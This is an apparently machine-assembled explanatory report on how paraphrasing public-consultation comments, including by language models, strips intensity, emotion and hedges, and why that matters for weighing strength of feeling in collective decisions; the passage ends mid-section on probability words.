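# How rewriting participants' comments changes their intensity, emotion and tentativeness

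## What is lost when a comment is rewritten in polite standard English

Public consultations, online deliberations and projects that survey people's values collect written comments, sometimes thousands at a time. Before anyone groups, summarises or counts them, a person or a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) may restate each comment. This rewrite step usually produces a standard-register paraphrase, a restatement in polite, grammatical, fairly formal standard English. The paraphrase tends to keep what the writer is for or against, but it can lose how strongly, angrily or doubtfully the writer put it.

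Take an invented comment about a town's bus service:

> Oh great, another bus "plan". They been promising us that damn bus for ten years and I am DONE waiting. Maybe a shuttle would help, I don't know.

A standard-register paraphrase of it, also invented, might run:

> I am dissatisfied with the delays to the bus plan. A shuttle would help.

The irony disappears first. "Oh great" is literally praise, and only the rest of the comment shows that it is meant as contempt. The quotation marks around "plan" show that the writer doubts there is one. In the paraphrase, this becomes "the bus plan", as though everyone agreed that it exists.

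The rewrite drops "Damn" and the capitals of "DONE". This doesn't change what the writer wants, but it removes two signs of how close they are to giving up on whoever runs the buses. The rewrite also changes the grammar of "They been promising", which is correct in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak, and in some other varieties where a speaker can leave out "have".

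The rewrite also loses factual detail. It drops the ten years, and "delays" could mean six weeks. It leaves out the promises, so it no longer shows that somebody promised a bus and did not deliver it. Changing "us" to "I" makes a neighbourhood's grievance read like one customer's. "Dissatisfied" is also too weak, since it could equally describe someone whose bus came four minutes late.

The shuttle sentence, by contrast, becomes stronger. "Maybe" and "I don't know" are hedges, words or phrases that weaken commitment to a claim. Without them, a tentative idea reads as a proposal. Real edits also remove hedges. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave language models essays that students had written in 2021, along with an expert's feedback, and asked for several kinds of edit. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving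 cars". Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added a condition that the student had not written.

In both versions of the bus comment, the writer supports a bus, is unhappy with how the authorities have handled it, and is open to a shuttle. The rewrite made the forceful part milder and the tentative part firmer, a narrowing of range that this report calls compression. A rewrite is likely, but not certain, to keep the writer's side. In the same self-driving-car edit, the student's reason was that the perks do not outweigh the cons, but the model reversed it, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

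### Five properties of a comment

"Strength" is too loose a word for what the paraphrase loses. Five properties need separate names:

- **Stance** is the side of a question that a comment takes: for, against or neutral.
- **Strength of view** is how much the outcome matters to the person.
- **Expressed intensity** is how forceful the wording is, as readers judge it.
- **Emotion** is the feeling that the wording conveys, such as anger, fear or relief.
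- **Expressed certainty** is how sure the writer sounds that a claim is true. Hedges lower it, and boosters ("definitely", "never ever") raise it.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewriting, illustrates expressed certainty with two scientific sentences. One reports evidence to suggest that X "may cause" Y, and the other concludes that X "causes" Y. Both concern the same relationship, but a reader would act on them differently. An even smaller change in wording can alter expressed intensity. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), a study of how models rewrite personal stories, observes that "I cannot stop crying" is more formal and less immediate than "I can't stop crying", though both make the same statement.

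The five properties do not rise and fall together. Four more invented comments show some of the combinations:

| Comment | Stance | Likely strength of view | Expressed intensity | Emotion | Expressed certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not consent to the road crossing my land. No offer will change that." | Against the road | Very high | Low | None shown | High |
| "Late AGAIN, what a joke!! Is it the new timetable? The roadworks? No idea." | Against the present service | Hard to tell | High | Anger | Low about the cause |
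| "LOVE the orange benches!!!" | For the benches | Probably low | High | Delight | High |
| "I may be misreading the map, but I think the new route misses the dialysis clinic. My mother goes three times a week." | Against the route | Very high | Low | Slight worry | Low |

A polite rewrite would barely change the landowner's refusal, which is already in polite standard English. It would remove nearly everything from the late passenger's comment except the complaint. In the dialysis comment, it could drop the hedges. "The new route misses the dialysis clinic" states as fact something that may be false, whereas the hedged original would prompt an official to check the map.

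Strength of view is a property of the person, while the other four are properties of the text. A reader has to infer it from the wording or from stated facts, such as the three trips a week, or ask the person. Rewriting can remove the signs that anyone later in the process would use to guess how much the resident cares about the bus, even though it doesn't make the resident care any less.

### From comment to decision

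Consultations differ in their details, but where a rewrite step exists, the chain usually looks something like this:

1. **Collection.** Participants type, post or dictate their comments. The bus comment arrives with its capitals and its "damn".
2. **Rewrite step.** A model or a member of staff restates it as dissatisfaction with delays.
3. **Grouping.** Software or staff put similar comments together. The bus comment may now sit beside comments from people whom a late bus mildly annoyed, because the restated texts look alike.
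4. **Summary or vote.** Somebody, or a model, writes a few sentences about each group, or participants vote on the restated comments. In a vote, people would be judging a shuttle proposal that its writer never quite made.
5. **Decision.** Officials or elected members read the summaries and the totals, often without opening the comments behind them.

Not every system has all five stages. On Pol.is, an online platform where participants vote on one another's short statements, the grouping happens while people take part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) gives Pol.is as an example of such clustering and warns that the hard part is keeping minority perspectives, which are often under-represented both in models' training text and in the summaries models write. Rewriting comments adds an earlier point at which these perspectives can be lost, and the summary then rewords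 the comments again.

If comments are paraphrased before they are summarized, an official who doubts the summary won't find the ten years or the "maybe" by going back to the comments in the group. Only a link to the original text lets the official recover them. People disagree about whether officials should give extra weight to angry comments, but even an official who would give them no extra weight needs to know that the commenter was guessing about the shuttle.

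### Why organisers rewrite at all

The most common reason for rewriting comments is readability. Run-on sentences, unfamiliar abbreviations and missing punctuation slow down anyone reading a large number of comments, and writers often like the cleaner version too. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), people assessed model revisions of requirements, which are statements of what a planned system should do. Most of their favourable remarks concerned clarity, readability and language quality. Twenty of the 26 participants reported no lost information in any of the five revisions they judged. Among the few who did, one found that the model had replaced words it should have kept, and another that it had missed the core of the requirement. These results are fairly good, but they do not carry over directly to comments about, for example, a bus, because requirements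 contain little anger or irony that a revision could remove.

Organisers also want to remove abuse without discarding the complaint that comes with it. If a comment calls a named official an idiot and then points out a dangerous crossing, a rewrite can remove the insult and keep the information about the crossing, which the council needs. A gentler option is for the platform to ask writers to reconsider before posting, which lets them decide what to soften. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* mentions two-step prompts that social media platforms have used for this.

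A colleague or neighbour may recognise a person's habits of spelling and phrasing, and rewriting hides much of this personal style. Van Nuenen tried to match models' rewrites of 300 personal stories to their originals using only character patterns and word length. The method found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 1.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. But rewriting the style doesn't hide the content, so a mother who says she visits the dialysis clinic three times a week is still easy to identify.

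Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025), in *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, treat the removal of emotion as a privacy benefit because it stops outsiders from using software to infer a writer's state of mind. Using 40 texts per emotion, they found that Apple's "Professional" and "Friendly" rewriting made anger much harder for such software to detect, while "Concise" made little difference. In a consultation, rewriting that protects residents in this way also removes their anger from their comments.

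Rewriting is harder to avoid when comments need translation. If residents write in five languages and the planning team reads only one, someone has to restate the comments, and that person must either find equivalents for the register, swearing and irony or lose them.

The most serious argument for rewriting is fairness, since readers may take a writer less seriously when they see non-standard spelling or dialect, and a paraphrase removes that cue. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) describes how institutions develop their own writing conventions and may then disregard responses that break them. His example, a plausible scenario rather than a measured case, is a city council that uses a language model to process comments on a development proposal. Models typically learn to summarise from formal text such as news articles and government reports, so they may misread or overlook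 informal comments from marginalised groups, and the summaries may favour people with more formal education. Sharoff also thinks models could be useful for turning personal stories into structured arguments, since deliberative forums tend to reward formal reasoning.

That is a real benefit, and it may decide whether anyone listens to some participants at all. But if a model summarises informal English badly, there is no obvious reason to trust it to rewrite that English before the summary. The misreading then happens during the rewrite, and the tidy result makes it harder to notice.

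### Why a model may move comments towards one tone

The instruction itself explains part of the loss. "Polite" rules out "damn", and prompts can exclude much more. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) produces neutral paraphrases with a prompt that includes the instruction "Avoid figurative language, emotional tone, or persuasive elements." A model that follows this instruction will remove the anger from the bus comment.

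A request for politeness doesn't require a model to drop "maybe", however, and models also change a text's register when the prompt specifies no style. Van Nuenen told three models only to rewrite the stories, and all 13 of his stylistic markers moved in the same direction as when he asked for improvement. Under the improvement prompt, contractions such as "can't" became rarer in transcribed speech and slightly more common in recollections that were already formal, which suggests that the models move both kinds of text toward a similar register.

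Why there should be such a destination remains a matter of hypothesis. Sharoff points to frequency bias, a model's tendency to choose the wording that was more common in its training text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look instead at the later stage in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. They argue that raters prefer familiar text, and they write the rating as

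r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model gave the answer before this training, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters reward typical wording for its own sake. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplies the probabilities, using 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness. Training on such ratings raises π_ref to the power 1 + α/β, where β measures how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. This makes likely wordings even more likely, and the effect is clearest among answers of equal merit.

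A comment has many acceptable paraphrases, so such a tie could arise, and "I am dissatisfied with the delays" could be chosen over "people here are fed up after ten years of broken promises". This is a conjecture, because the experiments concern jokes, stories and other open-ended tasks, where no source text constrains the answer. An angry comment in the prompt might instead make angry wording the typical choice.

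Other evidence does point to the later training. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave models about 500 words of human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. Llama 3 models without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, stayed fairly close to human grammar. Tuned models used nouns made from verbs or adjectives (nominalisations) at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The bus paraphrase similarly uses the noun "delays" where the original had somebody promising something. Reinhart and colleagues could not identify the exact cause, because developers do not publish how they tune their models.

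In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) disputes the role of tuning. He compared four models before and after tuning and found no statistically significant difference in how far their style departed from human text. This is weak evidence because there were only four pairs, and the average departure grew in three of them, in one about thirteenfold. His alternative explanation is still worth considering. He argues that models produce formal prose because people mostly use them in settings that call for formal explanation. A request to "clean up this comment" would be such a setting. Narrowing is also not inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some combinations of model and data produce too much variety.

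The common tone of rewritten comments is not necessarily calm. Emotion words became 14% more frequent in van Nuenen's rewrites, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that model edits roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative sentiment. A rewrite might describe the resident who was DONE waiting as "dissatisfied" or as "profoundly disheartened", and the stronger phrase is no closer to what the resident said.

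## Whether a collective decision should count how strongly people feel

If a council counts only how many residents are for and against a bus plan, rewriting "DONE waiting" as "dissatisfied" doesn't change the count. The lost intensity matters only if the decision should take into account how strongly people feel. Political theorists call this question the intensity problem and have debated it since at least the 1950s.

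### An intense minority and a mild majority

The American political scientist Robert Dahl set out the problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). If a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a bare minority very strongly prefers another, the first option wins under majority rule. In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968), Dahl wrote that even people who accept majority rule when both sides care roughly equally might find this result intolerable, and that probably nobody would advocate the rule for every situation. Hill (2022) notes in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* that Dahl blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences about what should happen to the western lands.

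Dahl nevertheless concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem. Such a rule would require finding out how strongly each side feels, and voters may not know their own intensity or may have reasons to misstate it. He thought American democracy had lasted because most citizens agreed on basic values, so the options that reached a vote were rarely intolerable to anyone. In an early review of the book, Douglas Morgan found Dahl's perplexity about how anyone judges intensity "peculiar". Morgan has a point, since people make such judgements about their friends every day.

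Kendall and Carey begin with an everyday example. Two couples have finished dinner and must choose between bridge, a film, chamber music on the radio and conversation. Three of them don't much mind which they do. The fourth, Mr Smith, is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon and very much wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey write that some theorists would easily conclude that Mr Smith should have his way, even if the other three all want the same alternative, because they would give up little and avoid a quarrel.

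Kendall and Carey accept much of the concern about quarrels, but they reject the idea that intense preferences should win "just because they are intense". They worry that Mr Smith will go along with bridge grudgingly, and that a political system that keeps overriding people like him will become unstable and get less cooperation from them than it could. They also complain that Dahl relies on stability and gives no ethical reason for abandoning majority rule in the hard cases, although their own argument relies heavily on stability too.

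Their answer is that each side anticipates how strongly the other would react, and gives way before it provokes a reaction that it can't live with. They illustrate this by quoting James Burnham's defence of the way members of the US Congress spend their time. Burnham argued that through chats, letters and lunches, members come to know "or, better, to feel" the competing needs of their constituents. Anckar argues similarly in *Intensitet och antecipation* that there is no proper method for adjusting decisions to intensity, but that democratic processes can make decisions somewhat sensitive to it if the people involved anticipate one another correctly.

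Anticipation is a modest remedy. Kendall and Carey give the American system "probably" an A+ for its handling of the Civil War because politicians such as John C. Calhoun saw disunion coming, but foreseeing the war did not prevent it. Still, their account fits a public consultation better than a voting rule does, because officials who read comments are usually trying to work out what residents will put up with. An official reading the original bus comment could guess that its writer no longer believes the authorities and may not cooperate with them again, but would have no reason to expect this from "I am dissatisfied with the delays."

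### Making people pay for strength

Quadratic voting is an attempt to do what Dahl thought impossible. In the version that Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proposed in *Quadratic Voting* (2018), people can buy more than one vote on a question, but each additional vote costs more than the last. The price of v votes is v². One vote costs 1 unit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and ten cost 100. The last vote in a bundle of v therefore costs

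v² − (v − 1)² = 2v − 1

so a second vote adds 3 to the bill, a third adds 5 and a tenth adds 19.

The square is there for a reason. Let u be what winning is worth to a voter, and p the chance, as the voter sees it, that one extra vote changes the result. Buying v votes brings an expected gain of puv and costs v². The voter does best by buying votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth, which happens at

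v = pu / 2

If everyone has about the same p, the number of votes each person buys is proportional to how much they care. Someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes and pays nine times as much for them. The vote total is then weighted by how strongly people feel, without anyone having to guess that strength from the way people write.

Other pricing rules don't have this effect. At a flat price per vote, anyone who values a vote at more than its price should buy as many as they can afford, so a few intense or rich voters would decide the outcome. If v votes cost v³, a person who cares four times as much buys only twice as many. As the exponent rises further, people who care more buy fewer and fewer extra votes, and the result approaches an ordinary headcount.

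If voters pay with money, wealth distorts the result, because a rich resident can spend more on a minor preference than a poor resident can spend on an urgent need. Lalley and Weyl would return the money to the participants, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. False identities are also a problem, because one person who would pay 100 units for ten votes could pay only 10 by buying one vote through each of ten accounts.

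Organisers can avoid the first difficulty by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across several questions. With 100 credits, the landowner who refused to let the road cross their land could spend 81 on nine votes against it, and would have 19 left for everything else. But a resident who cares desperately about every question then gets no more influence overall than one who barely cares about any. The votes then measure how much a question matters to a person compared with that person's other concerns. Hill defines intensity similarly, as how much a voter cares about one policy relative to other political considerations.

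*Storable Votes*, by Casella, describes a simpler scheme of the same kind. Each voter gets a budget of votes to distribute freely over a series of proposals, and the majority of votes cast decides each one. A minority can occasionally win when it cares strongly about a proposal and the majority doesn't. Every vote on a proposal uses the same amount of the budget, so voters have less reason to spread their votes than they would under quadratic voting.

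Both schemes would count how strongly the landowner objects, even though the polite wording of the refusal hides it. But they need an agreed list of questions before anyone can vote, and a consultation often collects comments to find out what the questions are. At that stage there are no credits to count, so an organiser who wants to know how strongly people feel has to judge it from their comments or ask them.

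### What a rewrite can do to the total

Suppose that an organiser scores each comment from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for), and that the original comments allow accurate scores. Sixty people mildly support a proposal, at +1 each, and forty strongly oppose it, at −3 each:

(60 × 1) + (40 × −3) = 60 − 120 = −60

The opponents win. If the organiser instead records only which side each comment takes, everyone counts as +1 or −1, the total is 60 − 40 = +20, and the supporters win, though nobody has changed their mind.

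A rewrite that weakens comments does not always have this effect. If it halves every score, the total becomes 30 − 60 = −30, and the opponents still win. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes the size of the total but not its sign. The sign can change when a rewrite compresses the scores, moving strong and mild comments closer together, as in the bus example. The table compares different readings of the same hundred people's comments.

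| How the organiser reads the comments | 60 supporters | 40 opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | +60 | −120 | −60 |
| Every score halved | +30 | −60 | −30 |
| Every strength moved halfway towards 2 | +90 | −100 | −10 |
| Every strength set to 2 | +120 | −80 | +40 |
| Side only, every strength set to 1 | +60 | −40 | +20 |

In this example, compressing the strengths halfway towards 2 leaves the opponents just ahead, and the result flips once the strengths have moved more than 60% of the way. When everyone has the same strength, the weighted total is the headcount multiplied by that strength.

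A rewrite that treats two groups differently can distort the result even when their views are equally strong. If fifty people score +2 and fifty score −2, the total is zero. If the rewrite leaves the first group's scores alone and halves the second group's, the total becomes 100 − 50 = +50, and the average strength of all hundred comments falls from 2 to 1.5. Weakening every comment by a quarter would lower the average strength by the same amount but preserve the tie, so an organiser who checks only average strength can't tell the harmful rewrite from the harmless one.

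These totals depend on three assumptions: that one person's −3 equals another's, that a −3 is exactly three times a −1, and that the numbers measure strength of view. An organiser reading comments, however, sees only the intensity people express and whatever facts they mention. Critics of counting strength object to all three assumptions.

### Reasons to leave tone out

The first objection is that people can exaggerate. If the sixty mild supporters learn that officials give extra weight to forceful comments, they can all write as though they were at +3, and the total becomes 180 − 120 = +60, three times the headcount result. When everyone writes forcefully, the organiser can no longer tell who cares more, just as if everyone had been equally polite.

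Hill's model shows when a display of strong feeling is credible. It has two candidates and three voters. Two voters are on one side of a policy and one is on the other. Getting the policy they want is worth 1 to voters who care mildly and more than 2 to voters who care intensely, so one intense voter can have more at stake than two mild ones. The candidates know which side each voter is on but not how much each cares. Before the candidates choose their policies, voters can do something that takes money or effort, such as donating, attending a rally or going to a public meeting. Intense voters sometimes give more money or effort than mild voters would be willing to, and candidates sometimes respond by siding with the minority. The majority then loses, but when the minority cares enough, its expected gains exceed the majority's expected losses.

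On this reasoning, capital letters are poor evidence of strong feeling because they take no effort to type. But signals that take effort are harder for some people to send than for others. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that town halls and public hearings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and shut out many working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers. A retired resident who attends every meeting may care less about the bus than a night-shift worker who manages to post one angry comment from a phone. Also, not everyone who writes angrily does so for effect, and the resident who wrote about the bus in capitals had no reason to think that anyone would use them to measure strength of feeling.

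A second objection is that nobody can check whether one person's −3 equals another's. *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) extends the Borda count, in which each option earns points according to its place in each person's ranking, so that differences in intensity affect the scores. This requires assuming that intensities can be compared between people. The paper also uses this assumption to define a good allocation, in which an item that two people both prefer goes to the one who prefers it more.

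Yet a headcount also involves a comparison between people. If it is meant to show which option would benefit people more, it works only if the two sides care about equally on average. An official who knows only which side each person is on can sensibly assume this, but the assumption is much less sensible when one comment mentions three dialysis trips a week and another praises the colour of a bench. Most people would compare those two without hesitation, relying mainly on the facts in the comments and very little on the punctuation.

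Others object that equality requires each person to count once, however strongly they feel. Dahl himself came to put equality first. According to Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019), his late book *On Political Equality* defends majority rule only as a means to political equality. Henry Mayo, whom Kendall and Carey quote, granted that it would offend common sense for a lukewarm majority to overrule almost as many passionate dissenters, but thought the case artificial. In his view it would hardly arise except with "alienated or permanent" minorities, so his reply offers those minorities little.

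Equality is a strong argument against giving angry residents extra votes in a referendum. It is a weaker argument in a consultation, where most residents never comment, so counting every comment equally doesn't give every resident an equal say. Giving everyone the same number of credits to use where they choose is one way to respect both equality and strength of feeling.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. How forcefully people write can differ from how strongly they feel, as the landowner and the late passenger showed. Studies of speakers and transcribers provide evidence on how closely the two match. Asking people to rate how strongly they feel may not settle the matter either. Kendall and Carey doubted that polls offering "strongly" and "mildly" as answers measure intensity in a way that is useful to a political system.

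This is a good reason not to score tone and add up the scores, but a much weaker reason to remove tone before an official reads the comment. An official who has the original can decide that the capitals mean little, or ask the writer about them, while an official who has only the paraphrase doesn't know there was anything to ask about.

### Whose speech counts as reasonable

The discussion so far has treated tone only as evidence of how much somebody cares. Some theorists of deliberation, in which people discuss a question and give reasons before deciding it, think that demanding calm speech is itself unfair.

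Lynn Sanders, in *Against Deliberation* (1997), argued that appeals to deliberation tend to favor restraint, caution and talk about the common good. Citizens who already speak that way get a hearing, while listeners may dismiss others however good their reasons are. She drew on research on juries, where higher-status members tend to talk more and have more influence. As an alternative she proposed testimony, in which people tell others what their situation is like, in their own way, without first having to look for common ground. A paraphrase is a poor substitute for testimony because it conveys the situation but discards the person's way of telling it.

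Iris Marion Young made a related argument in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). She distinguished keeping people out of a discussion from "internal exclusion", in which people are present but others don't take their way of speaking seriously. Listeners often treat a calm, general and orderly speaker as objective, and discount what someone says if they sound angry or hurt. Young wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count alongside argument, partly because they can put a problem on the agenda before anyone has a polished argument about it. For example, someone who says "They been promising us that damn bus for ten years" alerts officials to a history that the present plan leaves out.

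Amia Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) is about the narrower question of whether people should give up their anger when it harms their cause. Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt, or a fitting response to a real wrong, even if, as critics often say, it alienates listeners and makes matters worse. In her account, to be aptly angry is to appreciate an injustice, which goes beyond knowing about it, much as appreciating a painting's beauty goes beyond knowing that it is beautiful. Victims of injustice may then have to choose between responding fittingly and protecting their interests. She calls having to make that choice a further, "affective" injustice.

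The philosopher Martha Nussbaum distrusts anger more deeply. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) she argued that anger normally includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, which does nothing to repair the wrong. Srinivasan doubts that anger must include this wish, since an angry person may want the wrongdoer to recognise what they have done. The bus comment seems to fit Srinivasan's view better, because its writer shows no wish for anyone to suffer and even suggests a shuttle.

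Anger can also be mistaken. The late passenger is furious without knowing whether the timetable or the roadworks caused the delay, and may be blaming the wrong people. To judge whether anger is justified, a reader needs to know that the person is angry and what they are angry about. A rewrite that keeps the anger as "profoundly disheartened" but drops the ten years of promises doesn't show what the resident is angry about, and one that keeps the promises but drops the anger hides that the resident feels wronged by them.

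There is also a serious case for rewriting comments. Sharoff proposes that models turn personal stories into structured arguments to make their emotional force "legible in institutional contexts". Reforming how officials listen could take decades, and a resident who needs a bus this winter may reasonably care more that a letter is effective than that it is authentic.

Enríquez and colleagues also want software to flag offensive language and suggest other phrasings, while leaving real disagreement in place. They argue that the design of social media platforms favours loud, persistent and provocative people over thoughtful and marginalised ones, which is a further reason to be wary of unfiltered anger. Welcoming anger doesn't guarantee that others will hear the people Young and Sanders had in mind.

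Both camps accept that officials discount some kinds of speech. They disagree about who should adapt, and about whether a structured argument can convey what the original did. One of Sharoff's own examples suggests a limit to what such an argument can convey. Academic English turns "how quickly cracks grow in glass" into "glass crack growth rate", which is convenient as a term but no longer shows explicitly how the parts relate. The noun "delays" obscured the promises in the bus comment in the same way. A more careful translation could keep those relations, and the accusation, while still being formal and fairly calm: "The authorities have promised this neighbourhood a bus for ten years and have not provided it. Residents regard this as a broken promise."

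Who chooses the wording matters as much as how good the translation is. A resident who accepts a suggested version because they think the council will receive it better has resolved Srinivasan's dilemma for themselves, even if they shouldn't have had to face it. When a model rewrites the comment after submission, the organiser has chosen prudence for the resident, often without telling them. Enríquez and colleagues would have reason to object to that too, since they hold that technology should not distort the information people need for their judgements or limit people's choices without their knowledge.

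### Which tasks need strength

An organiser doesn't have to settle all of this before deciding what to keep. A good deal depends on what the comments are for.

Setting priorities requires some measure of how strongly people feel, because nearly everyone may favour everything on the list. Suppose eighty people would quite like new benches, at +1 each, and thirty badly need a bus stop at the dialysis clinic, at +3 each. The benches win 80 to 30 on a headcount, but the clinic stop wins 90 to 80 when support is weighted by strength. If only twenty people were at +3, the benches would win on both counts, so weighting by strength does not let every intense minority prevail. Some councils might still put the clinic stop first because of medical need rather than strength of feeling.

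Compensation depends on the size of the loss, so a rewrite does harm even if it weakens every comment by the same proportion. If a council paid £100 for each point of opposition, forty people at −3 would receive £12,000 between them. A rewrite that halved every score would keep the claims in the same order but cut the total to £6,000. In practice, no council should calculate compensation from the tone of a comment, since that would pay people to exaggerate. It would want evidence of the loss, such as lost land or longer journeys. A rewrite can remove that evidence too, and staff may not know to ask for it.

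Red lines, the outcomes that a person will not accept on any terms, need to be read individually rather than averaged or totalled, because one comment may be enough to stop a plan or start a legal dispute. A council that reads a landowner's comment "No offer will change that" knows not to spend six months preparing an offer. If a paraphrase turns the comment into "has concerns about the road crossing their land", the council may prepare one anyway. A search for angry comments would also miss the original, because its wording is calm.

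Other tasks don't require knowing how strongly people feel. If staff want a list of the distinct arguments for and against a route, each argument needs to appear only once, even if its author was furious or two hundred people made it. Plain restatements may even work better, because they make it easier to see when two comments make the same point. Statements that participants will later vote on can also be restated plainly, because the votes will measure support, as long as the restatement doesn't change what people are voting on.

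Even a bare list has to keep expressed certainty, though, or the resident's guess about the dialysis clinic would enter it as a fact.

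## What studies of speakers, interpreters and transcribers show

A resident's exact words indicate how strongly they feel only if forceful wording and strong feeling tend to go together. Psychologists and linguists have studied how closely the two are related, mostly in people who were not writing to a council. Other researchers have studied how interpreters, court reporters and editors restate other people's words. Like language models, these people change how strong a statement sounds.

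### Strong attitudes and strong words

Psychologists call a favourable or unfavourable view of something an attitude. *Attitude Strength* (1995), by Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick, treats an attitude as strong if it lasts, resists attempts to change it, and affects how the person thinks and acts. Survey researchers can't wait years to see whether an attitude lasts, so they usually ask about properties that tend to go with strength. These include importance (how much the person cares about the issue), certainty (how sure they are of their opinion) and extremity (how far that opinion is from neutral).

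A person can score high on one of these and low on another. The resident who loves the orange benches may hold an extreme opinion and be quite sure of it, without caring much what the council does about benches. Krosnick and colleagues (1993) measured these and other properties for the same people and issues in *Attitude Strength: One Construct or Many Related Constructs?*, and found that many of the correlations were low. Strength of view is closest to importance, so even an accurate measure of how extreme an opinion is would be a poor substitute for asking people how much they care. Certainty about an opinion also differs from certainty about a fact. The resident who may have misread the map is unsure where the bus will go, but probably quite sure that her mother needs it.

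Wording can be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment. For *The Language of Well-Being* (2020), Jessie Sun and colleagues had 185 people wear a small audio recorder for a week and report their emotions four times a day. A standard program then counted the positive and negative emotion words in their speech. The counts had no significant association with the emotions people reported. This may be partly because the program looks words up in a list, so it would count the "great" in "Oh great, another bus 'plan'" as positive. A human reader should do better. Most everyday speech also isn't about a grievance, so people have less reason to put their feelings into words.

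The signal is better over large numbers of texts. In *Mass-Scale Emotionality Reveals Human Behaviour and Marketplace Success*, Matthew Rocklage and colleagues (2021) compared the star ratings of online reviews with their wording. About half of all reviews on Amazon and Yelp gave the highest possible rating, so the stars did little to show which products and businesses would succeed. The emotionality of the wording predicted later success more consistently, for nearly 2,400 films, 1.6 million books and over 1,000 restaurants. The wording therefore carried information that a five-star rating, which resembles a tick in the "support" box, did not. But the researchers were predicting sales and bookings, which doesn't require knowing which reviewer felt most strongly.

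Writers also choose emotional words for effect. In earlier experiments, reported in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language* (2018), Rocklage, Derek Rucker and Loran Nordgren found that people trying to persuade a reader used more emotional language than people who were not. Nearly everyone who comments on a bus plan is trying to persuade somebody, so some of the force in their comments comes from the effort to persuade, although anyone who takes the trouble to persuade the council presumably cares at least a little.

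### What a swear word tells a reader

Swearing is a better sign of feeling than of honesty. Taboo words convey anger and frustration more readily than other words do, according to research by the psychologist Timothy Jay quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Well, Son of a Biscuit*. In *Indecent Influence* (2006), Cory Scherer and Brad Sagarin tested almost exactly the word in the bus comment. They played students a speech in favour of lower university tuition, with "damn it" at the beginning, at the end or not at all. Students who heard the swearing judged the speaker more intense and the speech more persuasive, but rated the speaker's credibility about the same. This was an easy test, because it used a single mild swear word in support of a cause that students tend to like. A stronger word or a less friendly audience might have produced a different result.

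The claim that people who swear are more honest rests on weaker evidence. Feldman, Lian and colleagues (2017), in *Frankly, We Do Give a Damn*, reported a positive relationship between profanity and honesty in three studies. One used a questionnaire. Another drew on about 75,000 Facebook users. According to a University of Cambridge press release, those who swore more also used more of the language patterns that earlier research had linked to honesty, such as "I" and "me". The third compared the 50 US states and found more profanity in states that scored higher on an index of integrity.

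*Honest People Tend to Use Less—Not More—Profanity*, a 2018 reply by Reinout de Vries and colleagues, disputed the questionnaire study. The questionnaire included a "lie scale", which asks whether people always do what they say they will and have only good habits. Feldman and colleagues treated near-perfect answers as a sign of lying. De Vries and colleagues argued that honest people behave better and can truthfully give such answers, which would reverse the result. They also found that people who scored higher on a standard measure of honesty reported less swearing. This seems a serious problem for the questionnaire study. The comparison of states has a different weakness, because a state can have both more swearing and more integrity even if the people who swear more are not the ones with more integrity.

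Feldman and colleagues warn that their studies are correlational and don't show that someone who swears more behaves better. An official reading the bus comment also doesn't need to know whether its writer is generally honest, because even a habitual liar can be thoroughly fed up with waiting.

How much feeling a swear word conveys also depends on how often the writer swears. The Cambridge press release reports that Facebook users in north-eastern states such as New Jersey swore more than users in southern states such as Mississippi. A "damn" from someone who rarely swears probably means more than one from someone who swears often. An official reading a single comment can't allow for this the way someone who has known the writer for years can.

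### "Maybe" as doubt and as tact

Readers interpret words for probability differently even before anyone rewrites them. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and colleagues showed people spinners with different chances of landing on a colour, and asked which chance a phrase such as "likely" or "doubtful" described better. Each person's answers were fairly consistent, but they differed a good deal from other people's.

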